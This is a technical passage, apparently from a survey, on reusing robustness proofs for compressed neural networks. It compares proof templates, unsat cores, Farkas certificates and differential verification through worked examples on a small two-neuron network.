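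For the larger convolutional CIFAR-10 network, a single template from the whole image worked best, placed at layer 3, which is one of the network's four convolutional layers. This fits Fischer and colleagues' observation that a template made from one part of an image has no width at convolutional neurons that depend only on other parts.

FANC searches for ε only among powers of one half, such as 1/4 and 1/8, and usually needs five to ten attempts to make a template. The ε it finds can therefore be little more than half the largest provable value.

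This has little downside. Ugare and colleagues found that an ε slightly below the maximum often gave templates that worked on more networks. This may be because smaller templates leave more margin for changes in the weights. The template T left a margin of only 0.05 on the original network, so the heavier last weight in the version rounded to halves was enough to break it. The smaller box [0.8, 1.4] × [0, 0.35] guarantees a margin of 0.345 on the original network and still guarantees 0.8 − 1.5·0.35 = 0.275 on the rounded one. I1's hidden box just fits inside it there, so the smaller template would have transferred where T failed.

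The layer k and the patch size κ are fixed before any compressed network is introduced. Ugare and colleagues chose them by running FANC on the original network with a few images and random sets of three altered pixels. They kept the same settings for every kind of compression and attack, so the tuning added little to the total computation.

### Widening a template for the compressed network

A smaller template is more likely to stay valid, but less likely to contain the shapes that the new prefix produces. Ugare and colleagues noticed that these shapes usually fit inside the old template at most neurons and extend beyond it at only a few. FANC estimates where the template needs more room. This takes less computation than enlarging the template little by little, which would also work but requires running the verifier through the suffix after each step to check validity.

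It runs the unchanged image X through the first k layers of the compressed network. This is an ordinary calculation with one number per neuron, far cheaper than propagating an abstract shape. FANC then draws a box of radius d around the resulting point and joins it to the old template:

T′ = the smallest box that contains both T and {y : ‖y − N′₁:ₖ(X)‖∞ ≤ d},

where N′₁:ₖ(X) is the output of the compressed network's first k layers on X. The join changes a neuron's interval only if the new value, plus or minus d, goes beyond the old limits. Everywhere else the template stays the same.

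The network rounded to quarters gives an example. Suppose that the stored template is the smaller box, [0.8, 1.4] × [0, 0.35], and the query is I2, in which x1 lies in [0.5, 0.6] and x2 in [0.3, 0.7]. The new prefix gives the following ranges:

- h1 ranges from 1.25·0.5 + 0.3 = 0.925 to 1.25·0.6 + 0.7 = 1.45.
- The sum inside h2 ranges from 0.5 − 0.75·0.7 = −0.025 to 0.6 − 0.75·0.3 = 0.375, and ReLU raises the lower end to 0.

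The hidden box [0.925, 1.45] × [0, 0.375] sticks out of the template at the upper end of both intervals. To widen the template, FANC would run the centre point (0.5, 0.5) through the new prefix, which gives the hidden values (1.125, 0.125). A box of radius 0.35 around this point is [0.775, 1.475] × [−0.225, 0.475]. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the lower end of the second interval can be cut off at zero. Joining the result to the old template gives

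T′ = [0.775, 1.475] × [0, 0.475].

The verifier now checks T′ on the new suffix. The margin is at least 0.775 − 1.25·0.475 ≈ 0.181, so T′ is valid. T′ also contains I2's hidden box, which completes the proof for I2.

In this example, any radius d from 0.325 to 0.43 works. A smaller radius leaves part of I2's box outside the template, and a larger one makes the template invalid. Ugare and colleagues give no formula for d and describe the widening as a heuristic. FANC checks validity after widening, so a poor choice of d cannot make it unsound, but it can lead FANC to reject a template that would have worked unchanged.

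Widening the templates makes FANC faster overall. In experiments with quantized networks, FANC with widening was 1.5 times as fast as DeepZ, compared with 1.26 times as fast without widening. However, only three quarters of the widened templates were valid on a 16-bit floating-point copy of one MNIST network. That copy was almost identical to the original, so the change in weights is unlikely to explain the failures. The more likely causes are the widening and the earlier replacement of zonotopes by boxes.

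Widening also cannot repair a template that is too large for the new suffix. With h1 at its lower limit of 0.7, the original network keeps the right label as long as h2 stays below 0.7/1.3 ≈ 0.538. Rounding to quarters raises the limit on h2 to 0.56, and rounding to halves lowers it to about 0.467. The template T, which lets h2 reach 0.5, would have to shrink to become valid on the network rounded to halves, but a join can only enlarge it. In the monograph, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the best template for a similar network may be much larger or smaller than the best one for the original. Finding it by adjusting the old template may be as hard as starting again.

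Unstable neurons also limit how wide a template can usefully be. Suppose the template sits just before a ReLU layer. If a query's interval for some neuron has both negative and positive values, so does any interval that contains it. Das and colleagues conclude that a template must be unstable at every neuron where any query inside it is unstable. A template that contains many different queries is therefore unstable at all of their unstable neurons. Each unstable neuron makes the calculation through the suffix less precise, until the verifier can no longer prove the template valid.

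Compression can make this worse. Suppose a neuron was always positive in the original network, but rounding its weights pushes its interval across zero for some queries. To contain those intervals, the template must also cross zero, which adds an unstable neuron to the suffix calculation.

### How similar the networks have to be

Ugare and colleagues measure the similarity of two networks by a number c. For an input X and a layer k, they compute

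δₖ(X) = ‖N₁:ₖ(X) − N′₁:ₖ(X)‖ / ‖N₁:ₖ(X)‖,

which is the change in the layer's output relative to the size of the original output. They leave out the rare case in which the original output is all zeros. The distance c is the largest value of δₖ(X) over all layers and over all inputs in a fixed sample, such as part of the test set. In their experiments the norm ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value in the layer.

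If the sample consists only of the point (0.5, 0.5), the two-neuron network's hidden values are (1.05, 0.15) and its scores are (1.05, 0.195). Rounding to quarters changes the hidden values to (1.125, 0.125) and the scores to (1.125, 0.156). The largest change in either layer is 0.075, so c = 0.075/1.05 ≈ 0.07. The same calculation gives about 0.19 for the network rounded to halves and 0.50 for the pruned one. T transferred only to the network rounded to quarters, which has the smallest c.

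Ugare and colleagues suggest using c as a quick test of whether FANC is likely to help. The test requires only ordinary runs of the two networks, so it takes very little computation compared with verification. When c is small, they expect the abstract shapes in the two networks also to be close together, and their experiments generally support this.

But a small c proves nothing about either network's robustness. It covers only the inputs in the sample, and the difference at another input in the same region can be larger, as Ugare and colleagues note. For an extreme example, suppose the weights of h2 in the original network change from 1.1 and −0.8 to 4.1 and −3.8. At (0.5, 0.5), h2 is still 0.15, so every later value is unchanged and c is zero. At x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.4, which is also in I1, h2 is now 0.94. The scores are o1 = 1.08 and o2 = 1.222, so the changed network gives this input the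 wrong label.

FANC would not certify I1 on this network for any value of c. I1 contains a counterexample, so no valid template can contain its hidden box, and no sound verifier can prove the query directly. The guarantee comes entirely from the validity and containment checks. A developer can use the distance c only to guess in advance how often those checks will succeed.

The definition of c also requires both networks to have the same architecture, since it subtracts their outputs neuron by neuron. Templates require this too, because each interval in a template belongs to a particular neuron. Rounding the weights keeps the architecture the same, and so does pruning individual weights, since they can be set to zero in the matrix. FANC treats a quantized network as the same network with rounded weights, computed in floating point. Retraining after pruning is also allowed, although it may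 change the remaining weights enough to make c large.

Removing whole neurons shrinks a layer, so the old template has intervals that belong to no neuron. In principle, the developer can fix this by keeping each removed neuron in the description of the network and setting its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero. The resulting network has the old shape and computes the same outputs as the smaller one. Each removed neuron now always has the value 0, so the template's interval for it must include 0. Widening the interval to include 0 keeps the template valid, because the suffix no longer depends on that neuron.

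*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), a later paper from the same research group, describes a method with the same restriction. A complete verifier splits a query into cases in which particular ReLU neurons are on or off. The method stores these splits as a tree and uses the tree to guide the verification of an updated network. Because each split refers to a particular neuron, the updated network must have the same architecture as the original.

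## Reusing the reasons that ruled out counterexamples

A template stores a numeric interval for each neuron, and it fails if compression moves a query's values outside those intervals. A complete verifier also records combinations of "on" and "off" neurons that no counterexample can have. This record contains no numbers, and MUC-G4, Li and Li's tool, reuses it on the compressed network.

### From a dead end to a minimal core

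MUC-G4 turns a query into constraints, with one variable for each neuron's input and another for its output. The constraints describe the input region, the weighted sums, the ReLU rule and the negation of the property. Any solution is therefore a counterexample, and the property holds if there is no solution.

To handle the ReLU rule, the solver splits on unstable neurons, as other complete verifiers do, adding one "on" or "off" assumption at a time. After each assumption, a linear programming (LP) solver, which works on systems of linear equations and inequalities, checks for a contradiction. A contradiction rules out the branch, and the property holds if every branch is ruled out.

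Often only some of the assumptions on a branch cause the contradiction. In Li and Li's small example, the solver reaches a dead end after fixing three neurons. The contradiction remains when it drops the third assumption and then the second, so the first assumption, that the first neuron is off, is enough to cause it. An unsat core is a set of constraints that cannot all hold, and it is minimal if removing any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. Shorter cores rule out more cases, and this one rules out all four combinations of the other two neurons. MUC-G4 shrinks the set of assumptions as soon as it reaches a dead end, so the core also saves work in the rest of the same search.

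Splitting on every unstable neuron would take too long, so MUC-G4 starts with a linear relaxation. For a neuron with input v in [l, u] and output h, it replaces the ReLU rule with a triangle:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v and h ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The triangle contains the whole graph of ReLU on that interval, along with some points that ReLU cannot produce. Every solution of the exact constraints therefore also satisfies the relaxed ones. If the relaxed constraints have no solution, neither do the exact ones, so a core found under relaxation is also a core of the exact problem. It may no longer be minimal, since the exact constraints are stricter and fewer assumptions might contradict them.

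A solution to the relaxed constraints, however, may not be a real counterexample. If it isn't, the solver restores the exact rule for one neuron and splits on it. It gives priority to neurons whose intervals extend about equally far above and below zero, because splitting on them tightens the problem most.

The two-neuron network needs such a split on a wide region W, in which x1 lies in [0, 1] and x2 in [0.25, 1]. At x1 = 0, x2 = 0.25, the triangle lets h2 reach 0.318, although its true value is 0. This makes o2 about 0.413, above o1 = 0.225, so the relaxation cannot prove the property. Splitting on h2 gives two dead ends:

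- If h2 is off, o2 is 0 and o1 is at least 0.225.
- If h2 is on, the margin is −0.23·x1 + 1.94·x2, which is at least 0.255.

The finished proof therefore leaves two cores, "h2 is off" and "h2 is on".

### Checking the cores on the compressed network

MUC-G4 rebuilds the constraints with the compressed network's weights and tests each old core with the LP solver. The solver also has to recompute l and u, because a triangle drawn for the old interval may not cover the new one. The old proof saves very little arithmetic, but it provides small sets of assumptions to test, so the solver doesn't have to search for them.

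If every core is still contradictory, the property holds on the compressed network, because the cores of a finished proof cover every combination of states of the neurons that the solver split on. In the example, "on" and "off" cover every possibility for h2. If a core is no longer contradictory, MUC-G4 searches only the branches that contain it.

The table gives the lowest margin in each of the two cases on W. A core survives if its margin is positive.

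| Network | h2 on | h2 off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.255 | 0.225 |
| Rounded to quarters | 0.484 | 0.250 |
| Rounded to halves | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Pruned | −0.005 | 0.225 |

Both cores still hold after both roundings. On the pruned network, the "on" core fails, and searching that branch finds a real counterexample at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.25, where the scores are o1 = 1.425 and o2 = 1.43. FANC would have returned "unknown".

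If the original query had a counterexample, MUC-G4 first searches the branch where the solver found it. It then tries the branches that the original search never reached, starting with the nearest, and checks the old cores last.

Li and Li represent pruning by multiplying each weight by 1 − p, where p is 1 if the edge is removed and 0 otherwise. A removed neuron stays in the constraints with all its edges removed, so an old core never refers to a missing neuron. The formula assumes that the remaining weights don't change, so it doesn't cover retraining. The soundness argument doesn't need this assumption, because the solver checks each core against the new network's weights, but retraining could make more cores fail that check.

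Yang, Chi and colleagues introduced DeepInc, a forerunner of MUC-G4, in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Solvers in other fields often reuse learned conflicts from one problem in the next, which works well if a few constraints change and the rest stay identical. Yang and colleagues considered this unsuitable for neural networks, where a small update can alter every constraint slightly. For each dead end, DeepInc stores the assumptions and the position of the one linear equation that produced the contradiction. It then rebuilds this equation from the new weights, tightens the bounds on its variables, and tests whether it is still contradictory. MUC-G4 stores only a reduced set of the assumptions.

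### How many cores survived

Li and Li tested quantization on ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. They checked two properties and counted, for each case, the share of the original network's cores that still held after quantization:

- In 17.4% of cases, all the cores were still valid.
- In 76.8%, between 95% and just under 100% were.
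- In the remaining 5.8%, at least 90% were.

MUC-G4 was on average 14.1 times as fast as the same kind of solver without the old cores, and it settled 34.2% of the cases that solver had left unknown. It did not help on some queries, most of which had counterexamples, but it lost little time on them.

The pruning test used eight small MNIST classifiers, ranging from two layers of 10 neurons each to two layers of 100 or twelve layers of 15. Li and Li removed 20% of the edges and tested each network on four images with ε = 0.1, for a total of 32 problems. In 47.2% of the problems, 80–100% of the cores were still valid, and in 16.7%, at most 20% were. These percentages fit 36 problems rather than 32. The average speedup was 9.2 times, but three problems ran much slower than without the old cores, because the cores did not help guide the new search.

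Pruning did more damage than quantization, even though 20% is much less than the 90% that Han and colleagues pruned from AlexNet. Li and Li suggest that quantization largely preserves which neurons are on and off, while pruning can disturb the relations between neurons. Their tests can't separate this effect from the difference between the two benchmarks, because they quantized only the ACAS Xu networks and pruned only the MNIST ones.

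The speedups need more caution than the survival rates. The baseline is Li and Li's own combination of a SAT solver, which handles the on/off choices, and an ordinary LP solver. They chose it to keep the search strategies of existing verifiers from affecting the comparison, and they concede that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. The figures therefore show that old cores help a basic solver on small networks, but not that MUC-G4 would beat a leading verifier such as α,β-CROWN starting from scratch. The averages also leave out every case in which both methods timed out. Since MUC-G4 takes the original proof as an input, the timings appear to exclude the time spent finding and shrinking the cores.

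### Proofs that a separate program can check

Some complete verifiers produce a fuller record, a proof that a much simpler program can check, because the verifier itself is complicated and may contain bugs or make rounding errors. If a property fails, the counterexample serves as the proof. If the property holds, the verifier Marabou writes a case tree in which each fork is a split on a neuron and each leaf is a case that leads to a contradiction, with a short certificate of that contradiction.

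The certificate relies on the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear constraints. Write the network's linear equations as A·V = 0, where V lists all the variables and A contains the weights, and let each variable Vᵢ have bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. For any vector w, multiplying the equations by its entries and adding them up gives a single equation, Σ cᵢ·Vᵢ = 0. The largest value its left side can take within the bounds is

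Δ = Σ cᵢ·uᵢ over the positive cᵢ + Σ cᵢ·lᵢ over the negative cᵢ.

If Δ is negative, the left side cannot be zero, so the constraints have no solution. By the lemma, such a w exists whenever the constraints have no solution.

For the "on" case on W, let d = o2 − o1, which is at least 0 in any counterexample. The equations are:

1. 1.2·x1 + 0.9·x2 − h1 = 0
2. 1.1·x1 − 0.8·x2 − h2 = 0
3. 1.3·h2 − h1 − d = 0

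The vector w = (−1, 1.3, 1) combines the equations into 0.23·x1 − 1.94·x2 − d = 0. The left side is at most 0.23 − 0.485 = −0.255, so the case is impossible. A checker only has to do this arithmetic, while the verifier had to find w.

### What a change of weights undoes

The forks of the case tree refer only to neurons and their states, so they still make sense on a compressed network with the same neurons. But everything numerical depends on A, so the checker would need the new weights and new bounds l and u, and would then have to recalculate Δ at every leaf.

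The old vector may still work, because the argument holds for any w that makes Δ negative, wherever it came from. On the network rounded to quarters, w = (−1, 1.3, 1) gives

0.05·x1 − 1.975·x2 − 0.05·h2 − d = 0.

The variable h2 no longer cancels, but Δ is about −0.444, so the proof still holds. On the network rounded to halves, Δ is −0.125, so the proof holds there too. On the pruned network, Δ is 0.005 and the proof fails. It has to fail because a counterexample exists.

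Full proofs also contain bound-tightening lemmas. For example, if a ReLU neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Each lemma has its own vector and may depend on earlier lemmas, so if one fails on the new weights, the lemmas and leaves that depend on it can fail too.

Rechecking a proof could take far less time than verifying again. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues timed two sets of queries on networks with 137 and 32 ReLU neurons. Marabou took 5.40 and 5.62 seconds on average to verify a query, and its built-in checker took 0.003 and 0.03 seconds. Their own checker, which uses exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of soundness, took 24.64 and 26.72 seconds, longer than the verification itself. The proofs were small, and the researchers had switched off the lemmas derived from ReLU.

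Proofs that use lemmas grow quickly. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues report that the average proof on ACAS Xu contained 302,021 vectors and took 66 seconds to check. They cut these averages to 52,890 vectors and 7.8 seconds, but verification took about 11% longer. Across six benchmarks, their best method made proofs 37–82% smaller.

Shrinking has two stages, which would affect reuse differently. The first stage finds the lemmas each leaf depends on and deletes the rest. It leaves Δ unchanged and achieves most of the reduction. On ACAS Xu, this stage alone cut the proof to 59,231 vectors. It would help reuse because fewer lemmas would need checking against the new weights.

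The second stage deletes lemmas that a leaf does use, as long as Δ stays negative without them. This uses up slack that could have absorbed a change in the weights. Rounding to halves moved Δ in the example from −0.255 to −0.125, a loss of 0.13. If dropping a lemma had already used 0.2 of the slack, the proof would have failed on the rounded network, although the property still holds there. Isac and colleagues wanted smaller proofs for one fixed network and did not test changed weights. Minimal cores carry a similar risk, since a core with one more assumption might still work after compression when the minimal one fails. MUC-G4 then has to search for assumptions to put back.

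### Learned conflicts on a single network

The newest work on reusing conflicts keeps the network fixed and changes the query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) adds a store of old conflicts to Marabou. A conflict can be reused without any check if the new query has the same network, an input region inside the old one, and no additional outputs that count as violations. These conditions only tighten the constraints, so a combination that was impossible remains impossible.

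When Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest ε at which an MNIST classifier is robust, reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35×. The speedup was 1.92× on queries about a spacecraft docking controller, which Marabou solves by splitting the input region into ever smaller parts. These speedups are much smaller than MUC-G4's, but they are measured against an established verifier. The researchers did not minimize the conflicts. In the MNIST test, the verifier recorded about 107 conflicts per task, but inherited conflicts closed a branch or fixed a neuron's state only about eight times.

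Compression changes the network, which breaks their condition, so each conflict would need a new check, as in MUC-G4. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) produces conflicts in a form that might make this check faster. It derives each conflict from the Farkas certificate of a dead end and stores the conflict with its own minimized proof. On a compressed network, a checker could first try the vectors stored in that proof with the new weights and call the LP solver only if they fail. PICID uses its conflicts only within a single verification run, where they helped it prove properties 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on average.

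## Bounding the difference between the original and compressed networks

Templates, unsat cores and Farkas vectors all have to be proved again on the compressed network, but difference bounds use the original network's proof unchanged. Suppose a developer knows that the original network's margin is at least 0.398 on a region, and can prove that compression lowers the margin there by at most 0.12. The compressed network's margin is then at least 0.278, which is still positive, so the network is robust on that region. The hard part is proving a bound on the decrease that is smaller than the original margin.

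### The subtraction rule

Suppose that no score changes by more than τ between the two networks, for any input in the region. Then the correct class's score falls by at most τ, and every other score, including the highest, rises by at most τ, so the margin falls by at most 2τ. If the original margin is at least m on the whole region, the compressed margin is at least m − 2τ, and robustness carries over if m > 2τ.

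The factor of 2 is unavoidable if the developer knows only τ, because the correct class's score may fall by τ at the same input where another class's score rises by τ. The rule also holds with the two networks swapped, because the argument is symmetric between them.

### Verifying the pruned network first

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, apply the rule in reverse, from the pruned network to the original. Their verifier runs partly on Ising machines, which search for the best setting of many binary variables, or spins. Pruning helps because these machines have few spins, and verifying a pruned network takes fewer than verifying the original.

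Let L and U be proved lower and upper bounds on the pruned network's smallest margin in a region. By the theorem, the original network's smallest margin in that region lies between L − 2τ and U + 2τ. The original is therefore robust there if L > 2τ and not robust if U ≤ −2τ. If neither condition holds, these bounds don't determine whether it is robust.

The theorem needs a value for τ, and Li and colleagues derive one from the weights:

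τ ≤ Σₗ ‖ΔWₗ‖ · Hₗ₋₁ · (‖W′ₗ₊₁‖ · … · ‖W′_L‖).

Here ΔWₗ is the change in layer l's weights, W′ is a weight matrix of the pruned network, and Hₗ₋₁ is an upper bound on the absolute values entering layer l in the original network. The norm ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. Each layer adds an error of at most ‖ΔWₗ‖ · Hₗ₋₁, and each later layer multiplies that error by at most the norm of its pruned weight matrix.

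The formula works for any change of weights, so it also applies to the two-neuron network rounded to halves. On I1, where both inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6], the first layer adds a difference of at most 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18, which the second layer can raise to 0.27. The second layer also adds up to 0.2 · 1.26 = 0.252. This gives τ = 0.522 and 2τ = 1.044, far more than the original margin of 0.398. Much of the excess comes from using 1.26, the upper limit of h1, although the changed weight in the second layer multiplies h2, which never exceeds 0.34.

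The product of norms is a bigger problem in deep networks. If each layer has a norm of 3, an error in the first of six layers can grow by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. Li and colleagues report no experiment on the transfer, so it is unclear how often their τ is small enough to be useful.

*DeepAbstract* (2020), by Ashok, Hashemi, Křetínský and Mohr, also proves a property on a smaller network first. According to Ugare and colleagues, the method builds this network by clustering neurons using experimental data, then transfers the proof to the original. They cite a speedup of 1.25× on fully connected networks.

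Both methods help a developer who deploys the large network. If the developer deploys the pruned network instead, the first step is enough, because it verifies the network that users will run.

### Why two separate verifications give a poor bound

Another way to bound the difference is to verify each network separately and subtract the results. On I1, box analysis places the original network's margin between 0.398 and 1.26, and that of the network rounded to halves between 0.5 and 1.2. From these intervals alone, the margin could fall by as much as 1.26 − 0.5 = 0.76. The calculation is also unnecessary, because the lower bound of 0.5 already proves the compressed network robust.

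The subtraction is loose because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. They never differ by more than 0.1, but subtracting their intervals gives [−4.1, 4.1].

They also tested whether existing verifiers could prove that a network gives the same output as an exact copy of itself. They joined the two copies into one network that computes the difference between their outputs, which is always zero. DeepPoly could not prove that the difference was small, however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second.

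### Following the difference through each layer

ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart and tracks an interval for the difference between them, along with the usual interval for each neuron. This is called differential verification. As with templates, both networks must have the same architecture.

Write n and n′ for the values of a neuron in the original and compressed networks, and w and w′ for the weights that multiply them. The difference they pass on is

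w′·n′ − w·n = w′·(n′ − n) + (w′ − w)·n.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. ReluDiff sums these over all the incoming connections and then applies ReLU to the result:

- If both neurons are always on, the difference passes through unchanged.
- If both are always off, the difference becomes zero.
- If both are unstable, ReLU may shrink the difference but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign.

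Similar rules cover the remaining combinations. An unstable neuron loosens the bounds less here than in ordinary verification, because if the inputs to a pair of neurons differ by at most 0.01, their outputs also differ by at most 0.01, however wide the neurons' own intervals are.

If the final bound is too large, ReluDiff splits the region and tries again on each part. It chooses which input to split by comparing the two networks' gradients, because an input that affects both networks equally contributes little to their difference.

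### The network rounded to halves

On I1, the differences between the network rounded to halves and the original are as follows:

1. The change in o1 is (x1 + x2) − (1.2·x1 + 0.9·x2) = −0.2·x1 + 0.1·x2, which lies between −0.08 and −0.02.
2. The change in the input to h2 is −0.1·x1 − 0.2·x2, which lies between −0.18 and −0.12. Both versions of h2 are unstable, so after ReLU the change lies between −0.18 and 0.
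3. The change in o2 is 1.5·h2′ − 1.3·h2 = 1.3·(h2′ − h2) + 0.2·h2′. Since h2′ lies between 0 and 0.2, the change lies between −0.234 and 0.04.

Step 3 swaps the roles of the two networks in the weight formula. ReluDiff's version gives the wider interval [−0.27, 0.068]. Both versions are sound, so a verifier could compute both and keep the tighter limits.

The largest change in either score is 0.234, so the general rule allows for a margin loss of twice that, or 0.468. This is more than 0.398, so the transfer fails under that rule. But the 0.234 change is a fall in the rival's score, which increases the margin. The margin can fall by at most 0.08 through o1 and 0.04 through o2, or 0.12 in total.

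| How the loss is bounded | Largest possible loss | Margin left from 0.398 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from the weight norms | 1.044 | −0.646 |
| Subtracting the two margin intervals | 0.76 | −0.362 |
| General rule, 2τ | 0.468 | −0.07 |
| Following the change in the margin | 0.12 | 0.278 |

Only the last method transfers the proof. To use it on a larger classifier, the developer can add a final layer to both networks that subtracts each other class's score from the correct class's score. The verifier then tracks the change in these differences instead of the change in each score.

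Even so, 0.278 is a weaker guarantee than the 0.5 that boxes prove directly on the compressed network. Tracking the difference also takes more work than verifying the compressed network once with the same kind of shape, because the verifier must compute intervals for both networks. The method is more useful when the developer already has a precise proof of the original. DeepZ proves the true minimum margin of 0.638. Subtracting 0.12 leaves 0.518, slightly more than boxes prove directly, and even the general rule now leaves 0.17.

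The benefit is clearer for the pruned network, which Box analysis alone could not prove robust on I1. Removing the term −0.8·x2 raises h2 by at most 0.48, and o2 by at most 1.3·0.48 = 0.624. Subtracting this from the original margin of 0.638 leaves 0.014, just enough to prove the pruned network robust. The precise proof of the original network makes up for the crude analysis of the compressed one. Running DeepZ on the pruned network would still give a larger margin of 0.222.

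### Experiments with 16-bit weights

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three MNIST classifiers and one classifier that recognises human activities from a smartphone's motion sensors. They cut the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point and tried to prove that the target label's score changed by less than ε. (Here ε limits the difference between outputs, but in this field it can also mean the size of an input region.) They set ε to 0.05 for ACAS Xu, whose scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, and to 1 for MNIST, whose scores typically range from −10 to 10. The table shows how many problems each tool solved, with 30 minutes allowed for each problem.

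| Test | Problems | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST, every pixel may change by 3 grey levels | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST, 3 pixels may take any value | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Human activity | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

ReluDiff's advantage comes partly from having to split the region less often. For one ACAS Xu property, it checked about 66,000 subregions, while ReluVal checked more than 66 million. But splitting works best with few inputs, and ACAS Xu has only five. On the largest MNIST network, with four layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff solved only 22 of the 100 problems in which every pixel could change.

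*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) bounds the difference more precisely than ReluDiff at unstable neurons. At these neurons, ReluDiff often has to replace a formula for the difference with two constant bounds. NeuroDiff instead encloses the difference between sloping planes, which keep some of its dependence on the inputs. It also gives some unstable neurons their own symbols, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers.

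In their small example, rounding the weights to whole numbers gives these bounds on the change in the output:

- Subtracting separate bounds gives [−21.83, 21.12].
- ReluDiff gives [−3.11, 2.56].
- Sloping planes reduce this to [−1.97, 1.42].
- Adding a symbol for one neuron reduces it to [−1.65, 1.18].

On ACAS Xu with the stricter limit of 0.01, NeuroDiff solved 138 problems and an improved ReluDiff solved 91, summing over the rows of the reported results. Another experiment, on the largest MNIST network, let randomly chosen pixels take any value. With 24 such pixels, NeuroDiff solved 99 of 100 problems and the improved ReluDiff solved one.

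*DiffRNN* (2020) extended the approach to recurrent networks. These often use a smooth activation function σ instead of ReLU, and *DiffRNN* bounds the difference σ(x + δ) − σ(x) between the outputs of two copies of σ.

### Quantized activations

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff treat the compressed network as one with slightly different weights, so they don't cover a device that also rounds the values passed between layers. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) compares a real-valued network with a quantized one that rounds both the weights and these values.

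In this scheme, the scale is a power of two, and the device clamps any value outside the available range to the nearest end. A quantized neuron can therefore hit an upper limit as well as zero. This doubles the number of neuron-state combinations that the difference rules must cover, from 9 to 18.

In their small 4-bit example, quantizing only the weights changes the output by at most about 0.044 on the chosen region. Quantizing the activations too raises the maximum change to 0.067, about 50% more. A proof that considers only the weights could therefore give a bound that the deployed network exceeds.

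QEBVerif first propagates the difference layer by layer. If the resulting bound is too large, it writes both networks as one mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, an exact solver can then determine whether the difference stays within the required limit. QEBVerif adds the intervals from the first stage as constraints to make the solver's search easier.

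Zhang and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, using 4 to 10 bits for weights and activations and 8 bits for inputs. The difference analysis solved many more problems than subtracting separate bounds, and its intervals tightened as the number of bits increased. The exact stage then solved many of the remaining problems.

### From a difference bound to a robustness proof

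Ugare and colleagues object that differential verification cannot be used directly to prove the compressed network robust. This is fair for the published tools. ReluDiff's experiments bound only the change in the target label's score, and QEBVerif bounds only the change in the predicted class's score, so the correct score could stay almost unchanged while another class's score rises above it. The experiments also count proved difference bounds, not the robustness proofs that would still hold after subtracting those bounds from the original network's margins.

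This point goes too far as an objection to the approach. The proof for the network rounded to halves uses only the original margin and a difference bound. The approach still needs a stored margin for each query and bounds on either every rival or the gaps between scores.

A more serious problem is that the bound must be smaller than the smallest original margin in the region, even though the largest loss may occur at a different input. On I1, the original margin is smallest at x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.4, where rounding to halves raises it from 0.638 to 0.7. The largest true loss on I1 is only about 0.027, at x1 ≈ 0.436, x2 = 0.6, where the original margin is about 1.06. No input has both the smallest margin and the largest loss, but subtracting the bound from the smallest margin allows for one that does.

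Larger regions make this worse from both sides, since the smallest margin can only fall and the largest difference can only rise. Paulsen and Wang measured the average bound that a single pass could prove on the largest MNIST network, before any splitting:

| Change allowed in every pixel, in grey levels | Improved ReluDiff | NeuroDiff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 0.79 |
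| 8 | 3.80 | 1.30 |

If NeuroDiff's average held for every score, the original margin would have to exceed 0.4 for a change of 3 grey levels and 2.6 for a change of 8. These figures are for mild compression, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, and for small regions. A change of 8 grey levels out of 255 is about 0.03, less than a third of the ε = 0.1 used in many of the template experiments. Coarser quantization or a wider region would require a larger margin.

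Unlike templates, difference bounds also don't save computation by sharing one proof among many queries. The smallest box that contains all 729 patch queries lets every pixel take any value, so a single difference bound over that box is likely to be too loose. The developer would otherwise have to bound the difference separately for each patch.

### Checking that the labels agree

Some applications need the compressed network to behave like the original, whether or not the original is robust. Equivalence checking has two common definitions of this requirement. The first is that every output of the two networks agrees within a fixed distance, which a difference bound establishes. The second is that both networks give the same top label for every input in the region.

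If the original network labels every input in a region correctly and the compressed network always gives the same labels, the compressed network is robust there too. This requires no margin, and the two networks' scores may differ widely. For example, doubling every score leaves all the labels the same.

But label agreement usually fails on regions that cross a decision boundary, because compression tends to move the boundary. For example, the network rounded to halves mislabels the input x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.1, while the original chooses the first class, with scores of 0.81 and 0.754. The two networks are therefore not equivalent on any region that contains this input, although both are robust on I1.

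*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), which introduced the tool VeryDiff, requires the labels to agree only where the original network is confident enough. This excludes inputs close to the original network's decision boundary, where a small change in the scores can change the label. The subtraction rule has the same effect, since it guarantees agreement wherever the original margin exceeds 2τ. Statistical methods relax the requirement differently, by estimating how often the networks disagree.

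### Neural controllers in a loop

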